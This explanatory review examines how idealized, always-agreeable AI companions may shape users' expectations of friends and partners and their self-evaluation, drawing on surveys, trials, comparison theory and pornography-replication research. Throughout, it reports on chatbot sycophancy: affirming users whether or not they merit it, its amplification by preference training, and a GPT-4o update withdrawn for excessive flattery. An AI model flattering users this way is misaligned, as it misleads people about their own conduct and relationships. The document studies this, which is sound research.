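# Psychological effects of idealized, always-agreeable AI companions on their users

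## What is an idealized, always-agreeable AI companion, and who uses one?

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for friendship, emotional support or romance. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, and many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Both kinds can offer more patience, attention and agreement than a friend or partner could sustain. Psychologists and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether regular users come to expect more from other people, and whether constant approval changes how users see themselves.

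Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her friend Dana cancelled dinner an hour beforehand, for the third time in two months. She sent Dana an angry message, Dana has not answered, and she is thinking of ending the friendship. A sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging reply might all begin, "I'm sorry, that sounds like a miserable evening." The sycophantic reply might continue, "You were right to tell her, and walking away from someone who treats you like this is self-respect." The neutral one might continue, "Dana may have stopped making an effort, or something may be going on in her life. You could end it, wait, or ask her." The challenging one might continue, "But you're about to drop a friend without knowing why she cancelled. How would your message read to someone having a bad month?"

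In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) built chatbots of these three kinds, all from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The chatbots had the same instructions on tone and conversational style, and differed only in how they handled the user's views. The neutral version took the most work because models lean towards agreement by default, so the researchers passed each draft through the model a second time to remove leftover validation.

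### Four properties that often travel together

The three replies about Dana differ in how much they agree with the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm the user's views and actions whether or not they merit it. Researchers can check whether a user is right about a factual question, and some technical work counts only agreement with a false belief as sycophancy. But nobody outside the quarrel knows whether Dana deserved the message, so studies of personal advice tend to measure how actively a chatbot affirms the user, and some of the users it affirms will be in the right. In their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with this by choosing topics where the user had done, or was considering, something arguably unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

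Warmth is a friendly, caring manner, and all three replies have it. A reply can also agree coldly ("Correct. She is unreliable. End it."). An experiment that compares a warm, agreeing chatbot with a cold, disagreeing one cannot separate the effect of warmth from the effect of agreement.

An AI companion can be constantly available whatever its replies contain. The woman could write at three in the morning, tell the same story nine times, and get a full answer each time. One ChatGPT user quoted in *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) said that no human would put up with someone asking "But why?" for twelve hours a day.

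Users can also customize a companion to match their ideal. On Replika, an app that its makers market for companionship, users design an avatar, name it and choose whether it is a friend or a romantic partner. A divorced 43-year-old man told Manoli and colleagues that he had stopped looking for human dates once he met his Replika, because people come with "baggage", such as a pet he is allergic to. A 50-year-old woman, heartbroken after her Replika wrote that it wanted a week or two away from her, erased the conversation from its memory.

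An idealized companion has more patience, attention, availability or (where it has an image) beauty than a person could sustain. It need not be sycophantic. A chatbot that questioned the woman's account of Dana with inexhaustible patience would be idealized but not agreeable, so evidence about one property does not automatically apply to the other. Real companions also vary in how agreeable they are. In Axios's *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, Sara Megan Kay, who calls her Replika her husband, says he is agreeable by nature but does tell her no. The head of Nomi.AI, another companion app, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in the industry.

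### A type of product and a way of using one

Replika and Character.AI, where users talk with invented personalities, are designed for relationships. People also use Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini as companions, though these are not designed for that, so a Stanford workshop report treats companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category" (Linthicum, 2026, *AI Companions*).

The closest comparison of the two sorts of product comes from Manoli and colleagues, who surveyed 101 ChatGPT users and 101 Replika users and interviewed 15 of each. Participants ranked sixteen roles the chatbot might play, with 16 as the most important. ChatGPT users ranked assistant first, at an average of 14.2, and friend much lower, at 7.2. Replika users ranked friend first, at 13.0. These top choices match how the products are marketed, but both groups also ranked advisor high (12.9 for ChatGPT, 10.6 for Replika),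 and Replika users gave assistant and partner the same average rank, 10.0.

The interviews also show overlap in how people use ChatGPT and Replika. About a third of the ChatGPT users had found some emotional use for it, often after a major change in their lives. For example, a 23-year-old student who felt isolated after moving to a new city began to use it like a counsellor. About half of the Replika users gave their companion practical jobs, such as help with writing. One woman kept two Replikas, a friend and a mentor, and consulted the mentor about her relationship with the friend. A divorced 52-year-old man said of his Replika, "She's like a person but better", though he also said that a walk in the park with her was not the same as holding someone's hand. All these people used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and the researchers found many of them in online fan groups,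 so the study is useful for understanding heavy use but not for estimating how common it is.

### Why training favours agreement

Training can make a chatbot flattering, usually without its developers intending it. After a language model has learned from text, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, fit a "reward model" that predicts those choices, and train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. If raters like to be told they are right, agreeing earns a higher score. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, who found that evaluators in rating data from the AI company Anthropic were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that under light training, the rise in a model's rate of agreeing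 with a false belief is roughly β × p(1 − p) × (the average reward for agreeing minus the average reward for correcting), where p is the rate before training and β is the strength of the training. If a model agreed 40% of the time before training, a reward gap of half a point and a β of 0.5 would raise that rate by about 6 percentage points. If it never agreed before training (p = 0), the rate would stay at zero, so this kind of training amplifies an existing habit but doesn't create one. Raters also judge a reply within minutes of reading it, so they would rate the one about Dana before anyone could know how the friendship turned out. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three styles for three turns each, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to explain that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to,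 but they were no more likely than those who chose another style to say theirs gave the most useful advice. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering.

### How many people have one

The broadest recent American estimate is that 27% of adults who use the internet are AI companion users. It comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, for which YouGov questioned about 4,000 adults in May 2026. The survey counted people as companion users if they had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including romantic chat and "to amuse or entertain themselves".

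Among the 27%, two thirds had used a chatbot for entertainment, 38% for advice on personal matters, 32% to discuss their feelings, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. These shares imply that about 9% of online adults had discussed their feelings with a chatbot, 5% had turned to one when lonely, and between 2% and 3% had used one for romance.

These smaller numbers are close to the Pew Research Center's, which came from narrower questions, so the two surveys mostly agree even though they appear to conflict. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half use chatbots. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

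The best-known British figure comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had used AI this way, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and 5% had used a product made for companionship. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* makes clear that these last two percentages cover only companionship users, so fewer than 2% of all the adults surveyed had used a dedicated companion app in this way.

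The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) reports a similar figure, 31%, from a December 2025 survey. This is a share of regular chatbot users, not of all adults, and the question covered talking through problems and getting help with decisions.

| Survey | Who counts | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios, on a US–UK survey | Ages 18 to 34 | Some experience of chatbots for companionship | Nearly 80% |
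| Kirk and colleagues | UK adults | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support, past year | 33% |
| Oxford Internet Institute | Regular UK chatbot users | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | US adults online | Any of seven uses, including entertainment, past six months | 27% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults | Emotional support or advice, ever | 10% |
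| Pew Research Center | US adults | Companionship, ever | 4% |

Although many young people have tried a companion, fewer than 10% of 25- to 34-year-olds in the survey at the top of the table said they felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher share.

Use differs most clearly by age. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports emotional use among 20% of Americans under 30 and 2% of those 65 and over. The difference between men and women is less settled. More men than women (30% against 24%) met the Elon centre's broad definition, but the Oxford researchers found that women were more likely than men to use chatbots for personal and emotional support. The two studies covered different countries and worded their questions differently, so neither result supports a firm conclusion.

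Even among the Elon centre's 27%, most people do not describe their chatbot as a replacement for friends. About 31% called it a friend, but 59% would rather talk with friends or family, and 11% would rather talk with the AI. Some do see idealized qualities in AI, with 39% agreeing that it understands them better than most people do and 20% saying that it is at times more reliable than friends or family. However, 35% said that their chatbot at times agrees with them too much.

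### Trials, surveys and the size of an effect

In a cross-sectional survey, which questions people once and compares them, Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users reported more depression than ChatGPT users. Replika may make people depressed, but it is at least as plausible that depressed people seek out Replika, or that some third factor contributes to both depression and Replika use. For example, the Replika users also had lower incomes and less education. Researchers can adjust only for the differences they thought to measure.

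A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning people to groups at random. For their longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,400 US adults to talk with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot for three weeks, or to use no chatbot at all. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start, including in income and mood, so a later difference too large to be a fluke must come from what they were given. (Roughly, a difference is "statistically significant" if one that large would be rare when the treatment did nothing, by convention less than one time in twenty.) The meaning of a difference depends on the comparison group. Comparing the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one isolates the effect of agreement, while comparing it with no chatbot mixes in everything else about having a patient listener. A companion could easily look harmful in one comparison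 and harmless in the other. Dropouts matter too, because the groups may no longer be alike once some people leave. About 16% of the chatbot users did not finish all twelve sessions, at similar rates across the three versions.

Cohen's d is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how far individuals typically fall from the average. By convention 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 puts 58% of one group above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no difference. Between Replika and ChatGPT users, d was 0.37 for depression and 0.01 for extraversion. For how much love they felt for their chatbot it was 1.31, which would put about 90% of Replika users above the average ChatGPT user. A small d can still matter if hundreds of millions of people are exposed, but we can infer little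 from it about any one of them. Studies also differ in which standard deviation they use, so a d of 0.19 in one and 0.25 in another are practically the same.

Mediation analysis is used to estimate how an effect came about. In the three-week trial, people normally preferred close friends and family to the chatbot as a source of advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker (on a seven-point scale) with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. To test whether feeling understood explained the shift, the researchers estimated how much the sycophantic chatbot raised that feeling, then how strongly the feeling was linked to leaning towards the AI among people using the same chatbot. Multiplying the two gives the "indirect effect", here 0.22 points, or 59% of the total. The same calculation gave 48% for finding the conversations helpful and 34% for feeling good. These add up to 141%,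 which is possible because the three feelings overlap; someone who feels understood will probably also find the conversation helpful. A more serious weakness is that only the chatbot was randomly assigned, so a hidden third cause could explain why people who felt more understood also leaned towards the AI, just as it could in a survey.

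## What do theories of comparison predict?

In *A Theory of Social Comparison Processes* (1954), the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people have a drive to evaluate their opinions and abilities. Few of us can measure how patient we are or how good a friend we are, so we compare ourselves with other people, preferably people similar to us. Noba's textbook module *Social Comparison* explains that Festinger thought we also feel "a unidirectional drive upward" with abilities, meaning that we want to do better and look at those who do.

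An upward comparison is with someone who seems better than oneself, and a downward comparison is with someone who seems worse. *Agency and Communion in Social Comparison* (2020) points out that a comparison requires relating what one knows about the other person to what one knows about oneself. A woman could therefore admire her chatbot's patience for months without comparing it with her own. She could also use the chatbot as a standard for judging someone else, such as a friend who keeps cancelling dinner.

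### When a better example lowers a judgement, and when it raises one

A student who reads about a brilliant classmate may feel stupid, or feel that she could be brilliant too. The first reaction is contrast, because her view of herself moves away from the standard set by the classmate, and the second is assimilation, because it moves towards that standard.

Experiments find contrast much more often than assimilation. *A Social Comparison Theory Meta-Analysis 60+ Years On* (Gerber, Wheeler and Suls, 2018) pooled this research. When experimenters varied how well participants were doing relative to others, the estimated contrast effect was between 0.65 and 0.75 for judgements of ability and between 0.65 and 0.83 for mood. Prompting people to look for similarities produced only very weak assimilation. Few of the studies had a control group that made no comparison, so much of this research measures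 the difference between people who compared upward and people who compared downward. When people could choose and were under no threat, they mostly compared upward, although this was likely to make them feel worse.

That average may overstate contrast. *Relativity in Social Cognition* (Unkelbach, Alves and colleagues, 2023) argues that researchers will miss assimilation if they habitually pick standards far above or below the person judged, because milder standards produce it. It describes experiments by Barker and Imhoff, who asked people to rate a neutral computer-generated face beside a second face that ranged from far below to far above average on some trait. For extraversion (85 participants), the neutral face seemed more extraverted beside a slightly extraverted one (assimilation) and less so beside a very extraverted one (contrast). For trustworthiness (159 participants), assimilation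 faded at the extremes but never turned into clear contrast, and for dominance (158 participants) there was contrast without reliable assimilation. All these shifts were small, under a tenth of a standard deviation. Later experiments traced the differences between traits to the wording of the questions, so wording could also affect the results of surveys about chatbots.

Unkelbach and colleagues attribute the two outcomes to a quick first impression of similarity. People form it from obvious features, such as how extreme the standard is and whether it belongs to the same category as the person they are judging. They then look for evidence that fits the impression. Suppose the woman has her chatbot in mind when she wonders whether Dana is a good listener. If Dana and the chatbot seem broadly alike to her, she may remember the night Dana stayed on the phone until two, and Dana will seem more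 like the chatbot. If they seem different, she will think first of the cancelled dinners, and Dana will seem less like it.

A better example also has to seem relevant to affect people. Lockwood (1998), in *How Do People Respond to Role Models?*, describes earlier experiments with Ziva Kunda in which a highly successful teacher inspired future teachers, while a successful accountant had no effect on them. Lockwood then found that a shared struggle could make someone in a different career relevant. Students with low self-esteem reacted more strongly to a star in another field if that person had overcome poor university grades, but they then viewed themselves more negatively. Students with high self-esteem, who were more likely to think they could match the star's success, viewed themselves more positively. Gartzia et al. (2021) similarly found that role models raise people's expectations of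 success only when the role seems attainable.

Some qualities of an AI companion look more attainable than others. Nobody can answer at three in the morning every night, but most people could learn to ask a question before giving advice. The same chatbot might therefore produce contrast when users think about its availability and assimilation when they think about how it listens.

### What people expect, and what else they could have

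For judgements of a whole relationship, psychologists often use interdependence theory, which John Thibaut and Harold Kelley set out in *The Social Psychology of Groups* (1959). A relationship gives each person certain outcomes, meaning its rewards minus its costs. People measure these outcomes against two standards. The comparison level is the quality of treatment they have come to expect from relationships. The comparison level for alternatives is the best outcome they believe they could get outside the present one. Then:

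- satisfaction = outcomes − comparison level
- dependence = outcomes − comparison level for alternatives

In *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, Rusbult (1980) calculates outcomes by adding up a partner's benefits and drawbacks, each weighted by how much it matters to the person. She traces the comparison level to the person's past relationships and to those of similar people. The best alternative may be another partner or living alone.

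An example with invented numbers shows how a chatbot could affect a marriage even if the husband behaves the same as before. Maya gets outcomes worth 6 from her marriage to Tom. She expects 5, based on her earlier relationships, and thinks living alone would be worth 3.

| Stage (invented numbers) | Outcomes | Comparison level | Comparison level for alternatives | Satisfaction | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
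| Before the chatbot | 6 | 5 | 3 | +1 | +3 |
| Maya comes to expect more | 6 | 7 | 3 | −1 | +3 |
| Life alone also looks better | 6 | 7 | 7 | −1 | −1 |

Maya begins telling a responsive chatbot about her day. After a few months, being listened to at length feels normal, and her comparison level rises to 7. Tom listens as well as he ever did, but she is now dissatisfied with him. She doesn't consider leaving, because she still expects life alone to be much worse. Later she decides that evenings alone would be quite pleasant with the chatbot to talk to. Her comparison level for alternatives also rises to 7, and she now judges that she would be better off without Tom.

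If Maya's comparison level for alternatives had risen but her comparison level had not, she would still be content with Tom (+1) but have a reason to leave (−1), and a survey of satisfaction alone would miss the change. Rusbult also added investments, which are whatever a person would lose by leaving. If Maya's share in their home and their mutual friends are together worth 2, her commitment is 6 + 2 − 7 = +1, so she stays even though she is unhappy.

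The chatbot can raise Maya's comparison level only if she takes it as an example of how someone might treat her. It can raise her comparison level for alternatives just by making being alone more pleasant, as a dog or a good television series might, so she could come to need her husband less even if she never thought of the chatbot as a person.

The evidence about alternatives is better than the evidence about expectations. Rusbult asked 171 students to imagine being in a long-distance relationship when somebody new appeared. Commitment, the sum of three nine-point ratings, averaged about 18.7 when the newcomer was unappealing and 16.5 when the newcomer was appealing. She did not measure the comparison level, because most people cannot separate what they get from what they expect. She notes, however, that experimenters who change expectations do change satisfaction. Schaefer and Kornienko,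 in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, observe that research has dealt almost exclusively with alternatives. The worry that chatbots will raise expectations therefore rests on the less studied half of the theory.

People also seem to protect their relationships by playing down the alternatives. Simpson, Gangestad and Lerma (1990), in *Perception of Physical Attractiveness*, asked 204 students to rate the attractiveness of people of the opposite sex in magazine advertisements. On a scale from 12 to 84, men who were dating someone gave an average rating of 55.4, compared with 61.4 for single men. The averages for women were 61.3 and 67.5. Both differences are about half a standard deviation. Daters and single people may differ in other ways, but in a second study the two groups gave similar ratings to older people and people of their own sex, who presumably posed no threat.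 A married user who insists, correctly, that her chatbot is only a machine could be protecting her marriage in the same way.

### Why responsiveness matters more than looks

Perceived responsiveness is the feeling that another person understands, values and cares for you. *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* (2023) describes a process in which one person discloses something, the other replies, and the first judges whether the reply showed understanding, validation and care. In *Steps toward the ripening of relationship science*, Reis (2007) proposed perceived responsiveness as a central theme that could organize research on many kinds of relationships. In research reviewed in *Spanish Adaptation of the Perceived Responsiveness and Insensitivity Scale* (Alonso-Ferres, 2025), people who find their partner responsive tend to be more satisfied, feel closer, forgive more and handle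 conflict more constructively. Satisfaction may partly explain this link, since people who are happy with their partner will probably judge that partner's replies more generously.

A conversation with an AI companion consists almost entirely of disclosure and reply. The user never has to wait for a tired listener or spend time on the listener's own problems. A warm manner conveys care, an accurate summary of the user's story conveys understanding, and sycophancy gives more validation than most friends would think honest. *Can humans feel connected to AI?* (2026) identifies perceived responsiveness as a driver of the connection people feel with chatbots. This is consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, in which feeling understood seemed to play a part.

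A companion's looks are less likely to cause trouble than its attention. Many companions have no image, and anyone who watches films already sees people more attractive than those they date. Long, undivided attention is much scarcer, and it relates to a quality people care about in a partner. Driebe et al. (2023) report in *Probing the predictive validity of ideal partner preferences for future partner traits* that most people want a warm and trustworthy partner, and that ratings of a partner's warmth and trustworthiness are closely associated with satisfaction.

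A chatbot also asks for very little in return. In interdependence theory, a relationship's outcomes improve when it demands less of a person, as well as when it gives them more, so users might come to expect relationships to take less work and provide better listening. Smith, Bradbury and Karney, in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (2025), argue that because chatbots make only superficial requests, users miss the benefits of negotiating with a partner and making sacrifices for one. Keeler and Murphy, in *Chatbots and human-human relationships* (2026), suggest that getting the rewards of a relationship without the effort might lead people to socialize less. These are hypotheses, and Keeler and Murphy present theirs as a reason to do the research.

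### Do people judge partners by their ideals?

Garth Fletcher, Jeffry Simpson and their colleagues developed the ideal standards model, in which people have an ideal of the partner they want and judge an actual partner by how far he or she falls short of it. An ideal differs from a comparison level because people can want things they don't expect. Maya may want a husband who remembers every conversation but not expect any husband to do so.

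According to the model, a companion might do harm by raising the user's ideal of a good listener, which widens the gap between that ideal and the user's partner and so lowers satisfaction. This depends on people's ideals actually influencing how they judge the people they meet, and the evidence for that is weak.

In *Negligible evidence that people desire partners who uniquely fit their ideals*, Sparks, Daly and colleagues (2020) tested whether people are especially attracted to partners who match their own stated ideals. If Faye prefers kindness and Sonia prefers ambition, for example, kindness should attract Faye more than it attracts Sonia. The researchers found negligible evidence of this. Participants could easily name the three attributes they most wanted. But according to *Do We Know What We Want in a Romantic Partner?*, UC Davis' account of the work, these lists reflected no special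 insight into their own desires, and a random stranger's list would probably have served as well.

A later and much larger study found a modest effect. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) surveyed 10,358 people in 43 countries. When someone matched a participant's ideals one standard deviation more closely across 35 traits, the participant evaluated that person 0.19 standard deviations more favourably. This fell to 0.11 once the researchers allowed for how well the person matched what people in general want. On average, a single trait, such as humour, also counted for more with people who had a high ideal for it, but this effect was only 0.04.

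The single-trait result is the most relevant to the worry about companions. Suppose Maya's ideal for listening rises by one standard deviation, and Tom listens one standard deviation worse than average. If listening behaves like the average trait, her opinion of him would fall by an extra 0.04 standard deviations, which she would hardly notice. But Eastwick and colleagues compared people who already had different ideals, and a sudden rise in one person's ideal could have a different effect.

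People also depart from their ideals when they choose, and revise them afterwards. *The Relative Importance of Attractiveness and Intelligence to the Mate Preferences* (Fugère, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with hypothetical partners in which 201 women rated intelligence as more important than looks in a long-term partner, yet 73% chose the better-looking man, regardless of how intelligent he was said to be. The paper also cites earlier work by Fletcher suggesting that someone who ends up with a kind but humourless partner may come to value kindness more and humour less. Maya might likewise decide that listening matters less than she thought.

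So a companion that merely raises a user's ideals will probably do little harm. It could do more harm by making Tom seem a worse listener, because people are more satisfied with a partner who seems warm, whatever their ideals. It could also raise what Maya expects from day to day, which the studies of ideals did not test.

### Contrast, assimilation or a separate category

Users have described most of these reactions. In *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), an interview study of young adults who had dated AI companions, one woman said the experience made her realize she wanted a partner who would listen to her and comfort her. Another participant had come to want a partner who was "a little more obedient". A married participant in *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) called the AI a soulmate and their husband "the daily necessity". But the comparison helped some others in that study clarify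 their feelings.

Other users seem to put the chatbot in a category of its own. *She's Like a Person but Better* (2025), an earlier version of Manoli and colleagues' study, describes people who were deeply attached to a chatbot while denying that it had real human qualities. A study of teenagers, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), concludes that the bond is distinctive and relationship-like, not merely a substitute for friendship. Interviews like these show that the reactions occur, but not how common each one is or whether the woman who wanted a listener would have found that out anyway.

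| Prediction | Expectations of other people | Self-evaluation | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast | Friends and partners seem less responsive beside the AI | Users feel less patient or kind than the AI | After weeks with a companion, users rate the same human reply, or their own patience, lower than a group without one does |
| Assimilation | The AI is a model of good listening, and users see more of it in others | Users feel able to listen well themselves | Both ratings rise, and friends who don't know about the chatbot find the user a better listener |
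| Separate category | No change | No change | Ratings match those of the group without a companion, but shift if users believe a person wrote the messages |

Contrast has the most support from experiments in which people compare themselves with other people, and extreme standards, such as constant availability, tend to produce it. But people may not compare across categories at all. In one of Barker and Imhoff's later experiments, whether two faces belonged to the same racial category affected whether participants compared them, and a friend and a computer program differ much more than two faces do.

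People probably don't keep AI companions entirely separate from humans when they make comparisons. *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which AI built more closeness than humans did in deep conversations, but only when participants thought they were talking to a person. Knowing that it was a machine reduced the feeling of connection but did not eliminate it. An experiment on expectations could use the same method, giving everyone identical messages and telling only half of them that the author is an AI. If users judge their friends more harshly only when they believe the author is human, then putting AI in a separate category protects those friends from the comparison.

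Finding no average change would not establish this. Some users may judge their friends more harshly while others appreciate them more, which would spread out the ratings without changing the average. The study might also be too small to detect a modest effect, or too short for anyone's comparison level to change. A user who keeps the chatbot in a separate category might still find life alone more attractive, so researchers would need to ask both how happy she is in her relationship and how she would feel about losing it.

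Studies would also need to measure expectations separately from judgements. When Maya's comparison level rises from 5 to 7, her expectations move closer to what the chatbot provides, and her opinion of Tom falls further below it. The answer to a question such as "Do your friends support you as much as they should?" depends on both. Asking users to rate a scripted reply from a stranger would also keep the behaviour they rate constant, whereas real friends may behave differently if the user becomes more demanding or calls less often.

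A sycophantic chatbot may also change how users evaluate themselves without any comparison, because they may believe it when it tells them they are right. A trial of sycophantic and neutral companions can separate the effects of praise and comparison, because both groups have an equally patient listener to compare themselves with. If only users of the sycophantic companion become more certain that they were right, they are probably responding to the praise.

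## What did research on idealized media find?

Long before AI companions existed, psychologists tested whether looking at unusually beautiful people makes ordinary people seem worse. Douglas Kenrick, an American evolutionary psychologist, took the idea from the way objects feel warmer than they are to a hand that has just been in cold water. He wondered whether a face would likewise seem plainer to someone who had just looked at a beautiful one.

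Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres published a well-known test in 1980. Slate's *The Replication Crisis Meets Pornography* (2016) reports that male students at Montana State University rated a photograph of an average-looking woman, and that students who had just watched *Charlie's Angels*, a television series about three glamorous detectives, found her less attractive than students who had not been watching television.

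The same thing happens when people meet face to face. Bhargava's *Contrast Effects in Sequential Decisions* studied speed dating, where people meet a series of strangers for a few minutes each and say whether they want to see them again. After an attractive date, people were less likely to say yes to the next one. Almost all of this effect came from men. Only the most recent dates mattered, and the effect weakened as people gained experience, so it looks more like a brief distortion of perception than a lasting rise in standards.

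Whether people see faces one at a time or together also matters. In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness*, Parducci and Geiselman showed photographs one after another, and the same face got higher ratings when most of the others in the series were less attractive. This is called contrast. But in an experiment in *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, people saw three faces at once, and an average face in the middle looked better between two attractive ones, which is called assimilation. Talking to a chatbot and then to a partner is closer to seeing faces one after another.

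### Do centrefolds make men love their partners less?

All these people were judging strangers. In 1989, Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg tested whether the effect extends to someone the viewer already loves. They told men and women in relationships that the study was about controversial art. Half looked at abstract paintings, and half looked at nude centrefolds of the opposite sex. Everyone then answered questions about how attractive they found their partner and how much they loved them. Men who had seen the centrefolds reported less attraction and less love than men who had seen the paintings. Women's answers did not differ between the two groups.

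Kenrick's explanation resembles the comparison level for alternatives. He told Slate that seeing so many beautiful women changes a man's assumptions about "the universe of possibilities", so he feels less committed to his partner. Campaigners against pornography took up the finding, and it appeared in textbooks.

However, the study included only 30 men, who saw 16 images each, according to *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* (Lehmiller, 2016). *Perhaps Porn Doesn't Make Men Fall Out of Love After All* (Luntz, 2017) gives 63 men, but that is probably the total for both sexes. In a simple comparison of two groups of 15, a difference is statistically significant only if it is at least about 0.75 standard deviations. If the true effect were 0.1 standard deviations, a study this small would usually find no significant difference, and any significant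 difference it did find would overstate the effect more than sevenfold. A large effect in 30 men is therefore weak evidence that the real effect is large.

Nobody published a close replication for 27 years, until graduate students Rhonda Balzarini, Kiersten Dobson and Kristi Chin repeated the study. They expected to reproduce the effect and hoped to build on it. Kenrick advised them, and at his suggestion they used recent centrefolds. They ran the study three times online, with at least 120 men and 90 women each time, and found no effect on attraction or love in either sex. They also found no support for the effect when they pooled their results with the original ones.

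The three replications together included at least 360 men, which would have given the researchers roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, but they could easily have missed an effect of 0.1. The replications therefore make a large effect on partners very unlikely, at least for people who look at pictures like these on a computer, but they cannot rule out a small one.

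Kenrick told Slate that he was "shocked", though he called the work "one of the cleaner, nicer nonreplications". He suggested that online participants might have been less engaged, or uncomfortable because they were sitting in a café. Balzarini told Dolan (2017), in *Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners*, that she thought such differences in method were unlikely to explain the result, and that an effect that depended on them might not matter in actual relationships.

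Kenrick also suggested that "maybe the damage has been done," since in the 1980s a man might have seen a centrefold once a month, and now he can see thousands of naked bodies whenever he likes. Greenfield (2017), in *Cultural Change Over Time*, argues more generally that a failed replication does not automatically discredit the original study, because behaviour changes as societies do. If Kenrick is right, an experiment today could not detect the harm, because the men in the comparison group, who look at abstract art, have also seen thousands of idealized bodies. This is possible, but the same argument could excuse almost any failed replication, and a sample of 30 men is a simpler explanation. Researchers who study companions can avoid this problem, because they can still find plenty of people who have never confided in a chatbot.

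One later experiment did find lower ratings of partners. McLean (2025), in *Shiver Me Timbers!*, randomly assigned 144 people in relationships to watch half an hour of a pornographic pirate film, *Pirates of the Caribbean* or an animated pirate comedy. They then rated their partner's attractiveness and desirability on three questions, for a total between 3 and 27. Brown (2025), in *Pirate Porn Study Finds No Difference in Sexual Attitudes*, reports the averages for heterosexual men:

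| Film | Heterosexual men's average rating of their partner (3 to 27) |
|---|---|
| Pornographic film | 16.9 |
| *Pirates of the Caribbean* | 21.75 |
| Animated comedy | 22.39 |

The drop of about five points is large, but only about 47 of the participants were men, and some of them were not heterosexual, so there can't have been many more than 16 heterosexual men per film, about as many as in each of Kenrick's groups. McLean had predicted that pornography would not lower people's views of their partners. She also measured many other outcomes, and with that many, a few differences will probably appear by chance. For example, people who watched *Pirates of the Caribbean* were less uncertain about their partners than people who watched the animation, which no obvious theory predicts. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) reports no effect on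 women's ratings of their partners. The three larger replications deserve more weight, although they used still pictures and McLean used half an hour of film.

Even if McLean's result is real, nudity may not be the cause. Brown points out that men might react the same way to a swimsuit magazine. Sculley and Watkins (2022), in *The Great Porn Experiment V2.0*, partly tested this using photographs of strangers. In the laboratory, 123 heterosexual men rated photographs of women, watched a one-minute slideshow of pornographic actresses either clothed, nude or having sex, and rated the same photographs again. The type of slideshow made no significant difference to how much their ratings changed. However, all three groups saw attractive women in the slideshows, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing those women from the effect of seeing the same photographs twice.

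One possible reason that contrast affects judgements of strangers but not partners is that people already know what they think of a long-term partner. They know almost nothing about a stranger in a photograph, so whatever they saw a minute ago can easily colour their judgement. Simpson and colleagues' study of magazine advertisements suggested that people in relationships also resist temptation. *Manipulation of Self-Expansion Alters Responses to Attractive Alternative Partners* describes an experiment in which people wrote about either a time they felt strong love for their partner or a time they were very happy. Those who wrote about love then paid less attention to photographs of attractive alternatives.

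### Pornography and satisfaction outside the laboratory

Surveys find that people who use more pornography are slightly less satisfied with their sex lives and relationships. In a meta-analysis of 50 studies, reported in In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships*, Paul Wright and colleagues found a correlation between pornography use and satisfaction of −0.13 for men and −0.01 for women, where 0 means no link and −1 a perfect negative one. Differences in pornography use therefore account for less than 2% of the variation in men's satisfaction (0.13 squared).

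A weak correlation can still look large when groups are compared. In an analysis of 20,000 American adults described in Slate, men who had watched a pornographic film in the past year were 60% more likely to be divorced than men who had not, and 15% less likely to call their marriage "very happy". But unhappy husbands may turn to pornography, and divorced men may watch more of it because they spend more time alone.

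Studies that follow the same people over time can at least show whether pornography use or dissatisfaction came first. The sociologist Samuel Perry used interviews with more than 1,000 Americans in 2006 and 2012. Those who watched more pornography in 2006 rated their marriages lower six years later, even when he compared people whose marriages had started out equally good. Of the other studies described in In-Mind, several had similar results, and one of adolescents found no link with sexual satisfaction. A third factor could still affect all of these results, such as a loss of religious faith that changes both a person's viewing and their marriage.

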